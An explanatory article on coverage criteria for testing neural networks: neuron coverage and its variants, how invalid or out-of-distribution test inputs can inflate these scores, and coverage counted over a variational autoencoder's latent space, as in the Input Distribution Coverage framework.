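# Test coverage of neural networks measured over in-distribution regions of a learned feature space

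## What does it mean to cover the inputs of a neural network?

Test coverage measures how much of some domain a set of tests has exercised. Engineers have long used it on ordinary programs, and since 2017 researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, which are layered functions that learn a task such as image recognition from examples. One family of these measures takes its domain from the data instead of from the network. A second model, trained on the same examples, produces a short list of the features that vary among them. The tester then counts the combinations of these features that the tests contain, leaving out any test that looks too unlike the training data.

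Testers measure coverage because they cannot try every input. Even a function that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. An adequacy measure gives testers a rule for when to stop. The most common kind is a coverage criterion, which specifies a set of things the tests should exercise and measures the share exercised so far. Statement coverage counts the instructions of a program that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of its conditions, such as both sides of every "if". Some industries set a required level of coverage. For example, *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels.

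Testers measure code coverage because tests can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. Running a faulty line doesn't always reveal the fault, so testers also use the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately altered copies of a program or network that a test suite distinguishes from the original.

### Neurons in place of statements

Statement coverage is informative only because different inputs run different lines. If a bug is in a branch that runs only for one exact value, random tests will almost never reach it, but the coverage report will show that the branch was never entered. Statement coverage can't reveal such gaps in the testing of a neural network, because the network's code performs the same array operations on every input, every neuron computes an output every time, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues,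 2017) tested fifteen networks on ten randomly picked inputs each, and those inputs ran 100% of the code in every case.

Their replacement was neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. For a test suite $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

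A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so it is roughly like code that has not run. By this measure, the ten inputs looked much less thorough. With a threshold of 0.75, they covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and between 0.3% and 1.5% in three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

These percentages depend on choices that have no counterpart in code coverage. A higher threshold lowers the score. Where layers had outputs on different scales, Pei and colleagues also rescaled the outputs within each layer to between 0 and 1, so whether a neuron counts as active can depend on the outputs of other neurons in that layer.

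Marking each neuron only as on or off is coarse, so Ma and colleagues refined the measure. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. The range between them is the neuron's major function region, and the values below and above it are its corner-case regions. They use these regions to define three coverage criteria.

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* cuts each neuron's interval into $k$ equal sections and reports the share of all $k \times |N|$ sections that some test lands in.
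- *Neuron boundary coverage* reports the share of the $2 \times |N|$ corner-case regions, lower and upper, that some test reaches.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* looks at the upper corner-case regions alone, of which there are $|N|$.

A toy network shows how the four scores change. Its inputs are images of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the training images never have more than one pixel lit. Its three neurons, A, B and C, output the sums given in the table, or zero where the sum is negative. On the training images, each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.5 and $k$ is 4, which makes twelve sections across the three neurons. The scores are cumulative.

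| Test added (left, right) | A: left + right | B: left − right | C: right − left | Neuron coverage | 4-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2/3 | 3/12 | 0/6 | 0/3 |
| 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2/3 | 6/12 | 0/6 | 0/3 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 6/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The second image is the first to light the right-hand pixel, but neuron coverage does not reflect this because C stays under the threshold. The multisection score doubles, but its starting value of 3/12 is what almost any ordinary image would give, since one test puts each neuron into one section. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that in real networks, nearly all single tests get the same multisection score, which makes the criterion useless for ranking tests one at a time.

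A different problem with boundary coverage is that it counts regions no image can reach. None of the three neurons can output less than zero, and B and C cannot exceed 1, so five of the six regions are unreachable and no test suite can score above 1/6. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody knows the highest possible score, so a low score may mean poor tests or unreachable regions. On LeNet-4, a digit-recognition network of 148 neurons, Ma and colleagues found that the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered 70.4% of the sections at $k = 1{,}000$ and 9.1% of the corner-case regions.

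The only image in the table with any boundary coverage is the one that breaks the rule of the training data. This follows from how boundary coverage is defined, since inputs that resemble the training data seldom push a neuron outside the range it showed on them. A tester trying to raise this score will therefore tend to choose strange inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that invalid images can inflate plain neuron coverage as well.

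### Covering the input domain

All four criteria are white-box, meaning they use information from inside the system under test. Software testers have always had a black-box alternative, which ignores the implementation and measures how much of the input domain the tests cover. The two kinds complement each other, but black-box criteria are rare for neural networks. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers and classed only 12.7% of the coverage criteria as black-box.

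Black-box coverage starts from a list of factors and the values each can take. Suppose a program accepts drawings with four factors: shape (square, ellipse, heart), size (small, medium, large), horizontal position (left, centre, right) and vertical position (top, middle, bottom). There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations, and a tester could just about try them all. With 10 factors of 5 values each, there are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations, which is too many to test exhaustively.

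Combinatorial interaction testing doesn't require a suite to cover every full combination of factor values. It picks a small number $t$ and requires that, for every set of $t$ factors, each combination of their values, called a t-way combination, appear in at least one test. "Heart and large" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and so is "heart and left". The four-factor drawings have 6 pairs of factors with 9 value pairs each, or 54 in total. A single drawing contains 6 of these, and nine well-chosen drawings can cover all 54. For 10 factors of 5 values, there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, compared with nearly ten million full combinations. With $t = 3$, the number of combinations to cover rises to 15,000.

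The corresponding score, total t-way coverage, is the share of all t-way combinations that occur in at least one test. For example, suppose one drawing shows a small square at top left and another shows a small square at bottom right. Each contains 6 pairs and they share the pair "small and square", so together they cover 11 of the 54 possible pairs, or about 20%.

Testing only pairs or triples of factors relies on the assumption that most faults need only a few factors to coincide. An example that Pei and colleagues use for a different purpose illustrates such a fault. A network that distinguishes faces from cars may handle noses and red things correctly, yet classify a clown as a car because it was never trained on a red nose. Tests that cover each feature separately would miss this fault.

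Photographs come with no such list of factors. The specification of an image classifier is its training set, which doesn't list factors such as size or lighting, or their levels. Treating each pixel as a factor doesn't give a useful measure of coverage. The images in dSprites, a research dataset of simple shapes, have 64 by 64 black-or-white pixels, which makes 4,096 factors with two values each. An all-black image and an all-white image would together give every pixel both values and reach full 1-way coverage without showing a single shape. The five factors that vary in dSprites are horizontal position, vertical position, scale, rotation and shape.

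This gap between thousands of pixels and a handful of features makes another approach possible. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space that contains them. A model that learned this surface from the training data could be used in place of the missing list of factors. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed measuring coverage on such a learned surface. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, developed the proposal into a full framework using the same kind of model.

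### The variational autoencoder as a list of features

That model is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* introduced in 2013. It has two networks that are trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a spread for each of a few latent dimensions. These two numbers describe a bell curve over the image's possible values in that dimension. The decoder takes one value per dimension and produces an image (strictly, a probability distribution over images). The set of all possible combinations of these values is called the latent space. Byun and Rayadurgam used an eight-dimensional latent space in their coverage experiment on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each.

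For a training image $x$ with latent values $z$, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's output and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its latent values. Because there are so few of these values, the encoder has to use them to represent whatever differs most from image to image. The second term is a penalty that keeps the encoder's bell curves close to a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. By convention, the prior is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dimensions are independent of one another.

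For coverage, a VAE's penalty term matters as much as its reconstruction term. The penalty should make the codes gather around the origin in a known shape, so a tester can divide the space into pieces and count them. A plain autoencoder has no such penalty and may scatter its codes in any pattern, so a tester can't tell how large a region the tests should cover.

Byun and Rayadurgam use the thickness of a handwritten stroke to show how a latent dimension becomes a factor. If one dimension encodes thickness, its values run from thin to thick, and dividing that range into three gives a factor with three levels. Dividing every dimension in the same way makes it possible to count t-way combinations for images.

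Nobody chooses what a latent dimension will encode. When Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six latent dimensions on dSprites, five of them appeared to match the dataset's five features, and the sixth encoded nothing. *Generative Models* (2026) describes an extreme form of this failure, in which the encoder ignores its input and returns roughly the prior every time. dSprites is also a favorable case, because its makers generated it from five independent features. No one has the true list of features for house numbers or street scenes. The 2023 framework does not require that people be able to name the dimensions. A tester who finds a gap in the coverage may be unable to name what is missing, but the decoder can generate an example of it.

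### Invalid and out-of-distribution inputs

An encoder returns latent values for any array of the right size. A VAE trained on digits will place a picture of a shoe somewhere among the digits, where it could count as covering a combination of digit features. A measure of latent-space coverage therefore needs a way to decide which inputs count.

An invalid input is one that the system was never meant to handle. Ordinary programs often check for these inputs themselves. A square-root function, for example, can reject a negative number. But a network that sorts pictures of animals will label a car as some animal and raise no error. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's own set. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for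 Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that adds synthetic snow to photographs of power-grid equipment. A picture with plausible snow is valid, but one with so much snow that no expert could spot a defect is invalid, even if it looks like a real blizzard.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its likelihood under a model of the training data falls below a cut-off set by the user. This statistical classification depends on both the model and the cut-off.

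An input can be valid or in-distribution without being both. Riccio and Tonella showed images from five test generators to two VAE-based detectors and to 220 people. One generator had altered MNIST digits so that the background was often no longer fully black. No training digit looks like that, and the detectors rejected most of these images, but people could still read the digits. Of the 93 images on which the two human assessors agreed, one detector rejected 65 valid (readable) images as out-of-distribution, and the other rejected 60. Both detectors also accepted all 18 images that people had found unreadable. Another generator, which made ImageNet-style pictures, produced some images that were in-distribution but invalid. They were incoherent patchworks of fragments that people did not recognise as any real object, but the detectors accepted them because each fragment resembled something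 in the training photographs.

Studies of coverage mostly use the second notion as a proxy for the first. Ghobari and colleagues describe fitting the training distribution as part of what recent testing research means by a valid input. This proxy is convenient because a detector can sort thousands of images without human review. Riccio and Tonella found that detectors agreed with people 78% of the time across all their generators and datasets. When a coverage study reports that some share of its tests is invalid, the figure usually comes from a detector, with an error rate on the order of 22%.

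## Do neuron coverage criteria reward invalid inputs?

In 2021, Dola and colleagues used a detector of this kind to check the output of three test generators, which alter ordinary images until a network misclassifies them. All three can also aim for high neuron coverage. If invalid images raise coverage as easily as valid ones, a tester who wants high coverage may end up with a suite of mostly invalid images.

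### Valid and invalid tests on eight networks

Four of the eight networks in the study classify MNIST digits and range from LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, to a custom network with 1,300. The other four classify SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, and the largest has 28,884 neurons.

DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' generator, changes an image by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that most increases a target. The target combines neuron coverage with disagreement between several networks. The user limits the changes to lighting, to a small patch that hides part of the image, or to a "blackout" of small squares. DLFuzz also uses gradient ascent, but it needs only one network and keeps each new image close to the original. DeepConcolic combines actual runs of the network with symbolic reasoning about its neurons. It starts from a single image, and the researchers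 let it run for up to 12 hours. They gave DeepXplore and DLFuzz 500 starting images each per dataset.

To judge validity, they trained a VAE on the same data as the networks. The VAE estimates how probable an image is given its reconstruction of that image, and any image with an estimated probability below a cut-off counts as invalid. They chose the cut-off that best separated digits from pictures of clothing for MNIST, and house numbers from CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles for SVHN. With these cut-offs, the VAE wrongly rejected 0.3% of real digits and 2.4% of real house numbers.

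By this standard, 42% of the generated tests were invalid on average, but the share varied widely. More than 90% of DeepXplore's tests for every MNIST network were invalid with the hiding patch, compared with fewer than 1% with blackout. DLFuzz's share was 36% to 46% on three MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests.

The researchers then measured neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage with $k = 100$, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage separately for the valid and invalid tests. Eight networks, three generators and four criteria make 96 comparisons. In 72% of them, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. A few rows show how much the results differ.

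| Network | Generator | Criterion | Valid tests | Invalid tests | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | DeepXplore | 100-multisection | 11.3% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | DeepXplore | Neuron coverage | 38.5% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| ALL-CNN-B (SVHN) | DeepXplore | Neuron coverage | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| ALL-CNN-B (SVHN) | DLFuzz | Boundary | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Custom (MNIST) | DLFuzz | Neuron coverage | 71.7% | 48.0% | 71.7% |
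| Custom (MNIST) | DLFuzz | 100-multisection | 47.5% | 1.6% | 47.5% |

On LeNet-1, DeepXplore's invalid tests covered five times as many sections as its valid tests, and adding the valid tests to the invalid ones raised coverage by less than one percentage point. On three of the SVHN networks, though, every generator's full set of tests reached neuron coverage between 44.2% and 45.8%, including DeepConcolic's, which all came from one starting image and were all invalid. Neuron coverage on these networks therefore hardly depended on whether the inputs were valid. On the custom MNIST network, DLFuzz's valid tests covered far more than its invalid ones.

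### Unequal numbers of tests

The 72% figure is inflated because it includes 32 comparisons for DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so its invalid tests necessarily covered at least as much. Without those comparisons, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid tests in 38 of 64 (59%). They covered more in 29 and tied in 9, and valid tests covered more in the remaining 26.

The results also differed by generator. With DeepXplore, invalid tests covered more in 24 comparisons and valid tests in 5. With DLFuzz, invalid tests covered more in 5 and valid tests in 21. The most likely reason is the number of tests in each group, which the study did not equalise. Adding tests can never reduce coverage, so a larger group has an advantage whether or not its images are valid. DLFuzz produced mostly valid tests, while DeepXplore seems to have produced very few on MNIST. In a separate run from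 200 starting images, DeepXplore found an average of one valid test for LeNet-1 and three each for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5.

Differences in group size could account for much of the most striking row in the table, which shows DeepXplore's tests on LeNet-1. Multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into 100 sections, and a single test can reach at most one section per neuron, or 1% of the total. The valid tests could therefore have reached 11.3% coverage with as few as 12 images, while the invalid tests needed at least 58 images to reach 58%.

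Invalid tests sometimes achieve higher coverage even when there are fewer of them. On two SVHN networks, ALL-CNN-B and ALL-CNN-C, at most a fifth of DLFuzz's tests were invalid, yet the invalid tests had higher boundary coverage than the valid ones. On ALL-CNN-C, the figures were 1.6% and 0.5%. This is to be expected, because boundary coverage counts neuron outputs outside the range of the training data. But on the other two SVHN networks, DLFuzz's valid tests had the higher boundary coverage.

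Dola and colleagues made one comparison with equal numbers, using the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests for LeNet-1. DeepXplore's valid tests covered 36 of the network's 52 neurons (69.2%), its invalid tests 35 (67.3%), and both together 42 (80.8%). The invalid tests reached 6 neurons that the valid ones had missed, so adding them inflated the score by more than eleven points. However, the valid tests also reached 7 neurons that the invalid ones had missed. Dola and colleagues did not add a second batch of 100 valid tests to the first for comparison, so we can't tell whether invalid images are especially good at raising the score. With DLFuzz, the valid tests covered 24 neurons, the invalid ones 23, and both together 24, so the invalid tests added nothing.

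In the full results, all of DeepXplore's valid tests for LeNet-1 cover 38.5% of the neurons, but in this comparison the first 100 cover 69.2%. Neuron coverage can't fall as tests accumulate, so the two figures must come from different settings, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that the valid tests had low coverage partly because there were so few of them. The researchers added the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's target, so that the generator looked for valid images from the start:

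$$\text{new target} = \text{DeepXplore's target} + \lambda \times \text{probability under the VAE}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much validity counts. From 200 starting images per dataset, this version found 5.6 times as many valid tests as ordinary DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. On all eight networks, its valid tests reached at least as much neuron coverage as DeepXplore's valid tests. A high coverage score therefore doesn't require invalid images, but a generator that optimizes only for coverage and errors will produce many of them.

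*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan et al., 2021) compares real test data with nonsense text on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the words of 100 test examples until they had as many scrambled texts as real ones. They then measured how much coverage each set added to that of the training data.

| Criterion | Real text | Scrambled, same number | Scrambled, ten times as many |
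|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.191% | 1.001% | 2.554% |
| 10-multisection | 7.68% | 3.69% | 12.11% |
| 100-multisection | 1.92% | 2.99% | 5.31% |
| Boundary | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Strong activation | 0.11% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With equal numbers of real and scrambled texts, the real texts scored higher on four of these five criteria. The scrambled texts scored higher on the fifth, 100-multisection coverage, and on its finer version with 1,000 sections. With ten times as many scrambled texts, the scrambled texts scored higher on both multisection criteria and on neuron coverage, and about the same on boundary coverage. A tester could therefore exceed the scores of 17,500 real examples on those three measures by shuffling 100 of the examples enough times.

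*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that the real data should score higher. Yuan and colleagues ran the same test on images, using noisy copies of 100 pictures. Kim and colleagues found that copies of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures produced nearly the same overall pattern of neuron activity as the full test set. If so, a high score for the copies may be accurate. The objection is reasonable for pictures with faint noise, which are still pictures of something, but it is weaker for scrambled sentences.

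### What the judge counts as invalid

All the figures in the 2021 study depend on the VAE, so Dola and colleagues repeated the validity check with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel and computes its probability directly. It also rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests, but fewer of DeepXplore's than the VAE had. The two models' results differed sharply for DLFuzz. PixelCNN++ rejected every test for all four MNIST networks and more than 60% of those for SVHN.

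The researchers did not recompute coverage with the new labels, but the effect on the custom MNIST network is easy to infer. The VAE had accepted more than 99% of DLFuzz's tests for that network as valid, and these covered 71.7% of the neurons. PixelCNN++ classifies them all as invalid, so the study's clearest coverage advantage for valid tests becomes an advantage for invalid ones.

People disagree with both models about which inputs are valid. Riccio and Tonella had two people assess each of 100 DLFuzz digits. The assessors agreed on 99 of them and called all 99 valid, but the VAE-based model from the 2021 study rejected 59 of the 99. It matched the assessors' verdicts on only 11% of DeepXplore's digits, which often had the not-quite-black backgrounds described earlier. On SVHN, it matched them on 96% of DLFuzz's images but only 46% of DeepXplore's. Many of the MNIST tests that the 2021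 study counted as invalid are therefore probably readable digits. Its MNIST results are better evidence that coverage rises with images unlike the training data than that it rises with images nobody could label.

Some later work has replaced automatic validity checks with human judgment. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human assessors, partly because a detector can't determine whether an altered image still deserves its original label. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid, and a network that classifies it as a 6 is correct. Practice still varies. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues lists input validity as one of seven aspects on which researchers evaluate coverage-guided generators, and one of the measures it describes is the distance between the original and the altered image.

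### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately increased coverage while keeping the number of tests fixed, then examined the effect on the images. They used 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with four networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10, and two that predict a car's steering angle from camera images.

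They started from two standard adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes the network go wrong. To each they added a term that favours even activity within a layer, since spreading activity around tends to switch on neurons that were off. For one of the attacks, known as Carlini-Wagner, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l \mathrm{div}(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U)$$

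Here $x$ is the image and $\delta$ the change to it. The first term is small when the network gets the altered image wrong, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The third adds up, over the chosen layers $l$, how far each layer's outputs are from the uniform distribution $U$. The researchers varied the third term's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000.

Altering the images raised coverage modestly. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of the neurons on average, and the altered suites covered 17% more in relative terms. For one steering network, average coverage fell at the two highest thresholds.

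The method is indirect because measuring coverage is slow. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Harel-Canada (2019) explains that one measurement took between 1 and 94 seconds, while an attack takes thousands of steps. He concedes that using coverage directly might have been better.

The 2020 paper then correlated coverage with three properties of the suites. It counted a correlation as strong from 0.7 upwards.

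| Property | Measure | Strong support for coverage | Correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Share of images on which the attack succeeds | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two scores for realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even output | Spread of predictions over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The naturalness result is the most relevant to invalid inputs. One of the two naturalness scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the altered images with the originals using features from a separate image-recognition network. A higher distance means a less natural set. The distance rose with coverage in 24 of 32 configurations. Between two test suites for the same CIFAR-10 network, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 and the distance from 0.1 to about 3, and the images in the second suite are visibly much noisier. The result excludes MNIST because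 the scores are meant for photographs with a foreground and a background.

The added term might explain this, but group size can't, since every suite has 100 images. As $\lambda$ grows, the attack has to do worse on something else, which may include keeping the images clean-looking. The same problem affects the defect results. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with $\lambda = 0$ to 35% at the highest weight, possibly because adding a second goal made them worse at the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation, not as causation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless. However, they use causal wording in the abstract, where they write that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected". Most of the correlations with defects were weak, and both strong positive ones came from a single MNIST network under one attack. Under the other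 attack, the same network showed weak negative correlations at the same thresholds.

The evidence on biased output is even weaker, because fewer than half of the correlations were negative. In the paper's example, the researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised their neuron coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making images more like an 8 is an easy way to raise the score.

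### Replications and remaining doubts

Other studies also question the value of maximizing coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space defined by these criteria, while natural images are sparse in it. It suggested that test generators find errors because they search for adversarial images, and that high coverage contributes little. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which replicated a related study, found coverage-driven generation less effective than gradient-based attacks.

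The 2026 review by Kim and colleagues cites the Harel-Canada result without disputing it, but criticises the field for treating adversarial examples as the only faults that matter. Developers also make mistakes in a network's code or training settings. Kim and colleagues tested 101 CIFAR-10 networks deliberately altered to contain such mistakes. The ordinary test set distinguished 44 of them from the original network, and a set of adversarially perturbed images, which the original still classified as before, distinguished 46. Images pushed away from the training data can therefore be useful tests, and it isn't necessarily a mistake for a criterion to give them some credit.

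## How is coverage counted in the latent space of a generative model?

Byun and Rayadurgam proposed the first such count in 2020 and called it manifold combination coverage. The tester cuts each latent dimension of a VAE into intervals that hold equal shares of the probability. Together, the cuts divide the latent space into cells, and each cell is a choice of one interval in every dimension. Full coverage requires at least one test in every cell. With $s$ intervals per dimension and $k$ dimensions, a test suite $T$ scores

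$$\mathrm{MCC}(T) = \frac{\text{number of cells that contain a test from } T}{s^k}$$

For handwritten digits, eight latent dimensions were divided into three intervals each, which makes $3^8$ = 6,561 cells. The MNIST training images filled 88.8% of these cells, and 280,000 digits from EMNIST, a larger collection, filled 83.6%.

The cells did not hold equal shares of the real data. If the latent values had followed the VAE's prior exactly, the 60,000 training images would have left fewer than one cell empty on average, but they left more than 700 empty.

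### Why full combinations are unworkable

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One of the VAEs that Dola and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2023 had 63 usable dimensions. Dividing each into 20 intervals gives $20^{63}$ cells, or nearly $10^{82}$. A suite of 10,000 tests can fill at most 10,000 of them, so its coverage score is practically zero. Coarser intervals don't solve the problem, because even two per dimension would give about $9 \times 10^{18}$ cells.

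In 2021, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl developed their 2020 proposal further in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, although Dola and colleagues wrote that nobody had done so. They still required a test in every cell, so they used a small latent space. It had seven dimensions, each divided into five or six intervals, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Their largest suites had 10,000 tests and so could cover at most 12.8% of the cells with five intervals, or 3.6% with six. Byun and colleagues acknowledged that a smaller latent space makes the measure less sensitive to fine features.

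Empty cells can show what a test set is missing. The smallest example encodes digits into two dimensions with ten intervals each. Its 45 test images, chosen to exclude 2s and 6s, covered 34 of the 100 cells. Decoding points from the empty cells produced some images of the missing digits.

The other way to reduce the count is to drop the requirement for full combinations. Byun and Rayadurgam noted in 2020 that a t-way version was possible but did not test it. Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), the 2023 framework, is built on that version.

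### From an image to a list of intervals

IDC first discards tests that an out-of-distribution (OOD) filter rejects. It then passes each remaining test through the encoder and keeps the mean for every latent dimension, ignoring the spread. The mean is the most likely value, and using it instead of a random sample ensures that the same image always gets the same position.

The next step is to drop the noise dimensions, which hardly vary with the input. They arise because whoever designs a VAE has to choose the number of latent dimensions without knowing how many features the data have. If there are more dimensions than the VAE needs, the penalty in its training pushes the encoder to return the prior in the spare ones, whatever the image. For an image with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in some dimension, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior is

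$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

The divergence is zero when the encoder returns the prior exactly. A mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 2.5. IDC averages the divergence over many images and drops any dimension whose average is below 0.01. With an average that low, the means that the encoder returns for the images typically lie within about 0.14 of zero, so they carry almost no information. In the six-dimensional VAE for dSprites, the sixth dimension had an average of 0.0014, and the other five had averages about a thousand times larger.

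Keeping the noise dimensions would severely limit the coverage score a test suite could reach. Dola and colleagues give an example from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one noise dimension, the test images fell in the middle two of 20 intervals and left the other 18 empty. Every combination that uses one of those 18 intervals would remain uncovered however many tests one added. The maximum score falls further as the number of noise dimensions grows. One VAE for CIFAR-10 had 53 noise dimensions out of 64. If tests reached only the two middle intervals in each of those 53, no test suite could score above about 1.5% on 3-way coverage.

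Dola and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.01 by judgment, looking for gaps between the divergences of twelve VAEs on three datasets, and they advise repeating this process for new data. A dimension near the cut-off can still lower the highest possible coverage score. In the Fashion-MNIST VAE, they kept a dimension in which nine of the 20 intervals were unreachable. That VAE had 15 usable dimensions, so about 9% of its 3-way combinations were unreachable, and a perfect test suite would score about 91%.

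IDC then cuts every remaining dimension at the same points. For a set $P$ of $|P|$ intervals, interval number $j$ runs from

$$Q\!\left(\frac{j-1}{|P|}\right) \quad \text{to} \quad Q\!\left(\frac{j}{|P|}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, so $Q(0.25)$ is the value with a quarter of the probability below it. With four intervals, the cuts fall at −0.674, 0 and 0.674. With 20 intervals, each holds 5% of the probability. The ones next to zero are only 0.126 wide, and the outermost ones start at ±1.645 and go on forever.

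These cuts give equal shares only if the latent values follow the prior. If their standard deviation in one dimension were 0.5 instead of 1, the top one of the 20 intervals would receive about 5 of every 10,000 images instead of 500. Combinations of that interval with intervals in two other dimensions would almost never occur, and a tester would see gaps caused by the VAE's poor fit, not by the tests.

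Byun and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by placing the cuts so that equal numbers of training images fell between them in each dimension. But this method would also cut a noise dimension into equally full intervals, so tiny, meaningless differences between images would count as coverage. Cuts at the normal quantiles leave most of a noise dimension visibly empty. They also treat all dimensions alike, which simplifies the later calculation of how many combinations are possible.

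Some newer generative models have a discrete latent space, so counting coverage would not require dividing it into intervals. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, generates tests with a vector-quantized VAE, which maps each input to discrete codes.

### Counting the combinations

After these steps, each test is a list of interval numbers, one for each of the $k$ dimensions that remain. IDC computes total t-way coverage from these lists, with intervals in place of named values such as "small" or "left". Each test covers $\binom{k}{t}$ combinations, where $\binom{k}{t}$ is the number of ways to choose $t$ dimensions from $k$, and the score of the whole suite is

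$$\mathrm{IDC}_t(T) = \frac{\text{number of different t-way combinations in } T}{\binom{k}{t} \cdot |P|^t}$$

IDC's denominator is the total number of combinations minus those that lie entirely outside the target density shell, the region of the latent space that holds a chosen share of the probability.

Total t-way coverage is a lenient score, one of several that a tester could compute from the same combinations. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, give an example with four on-off settings in which the tests cover 19 of the 24 possible value pairs, or 79%. A stricter score counts only the pairs of settings for which all four value pairs occur. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, put that score at 2 out of 6, or 33%, for the same tests. Total coverage can therefore be high even when the tests cover some pairs of features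 badly.

The table compares the number of cells with the number of 3-way combinations for some of the 2023 VAEs, with 20 intervals per dimension and nothing excluded.

| Training data | Latent dimensions | Usable dimensions | Cells | 3-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 6 | 64 million | 160,000 |
| MNIST | 10 | 9 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 672,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 4 | 160,000 | 32,000 |
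| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 15 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 11 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 63 | 9 × 10⁸¹ | 318 million |
| ImageNet | 64 | 33 | 9 × 10⁴² | 44 million |

Even the largest 3-way count is manageable. Dola and colleagues used a free counting tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Mexican partner institute. The tool processed 10,000 tests in about 2.5 seconds with the six-dimensional MNIST VAE and 30 seconds with the 63-dimensional CIFAR-10 VAE.

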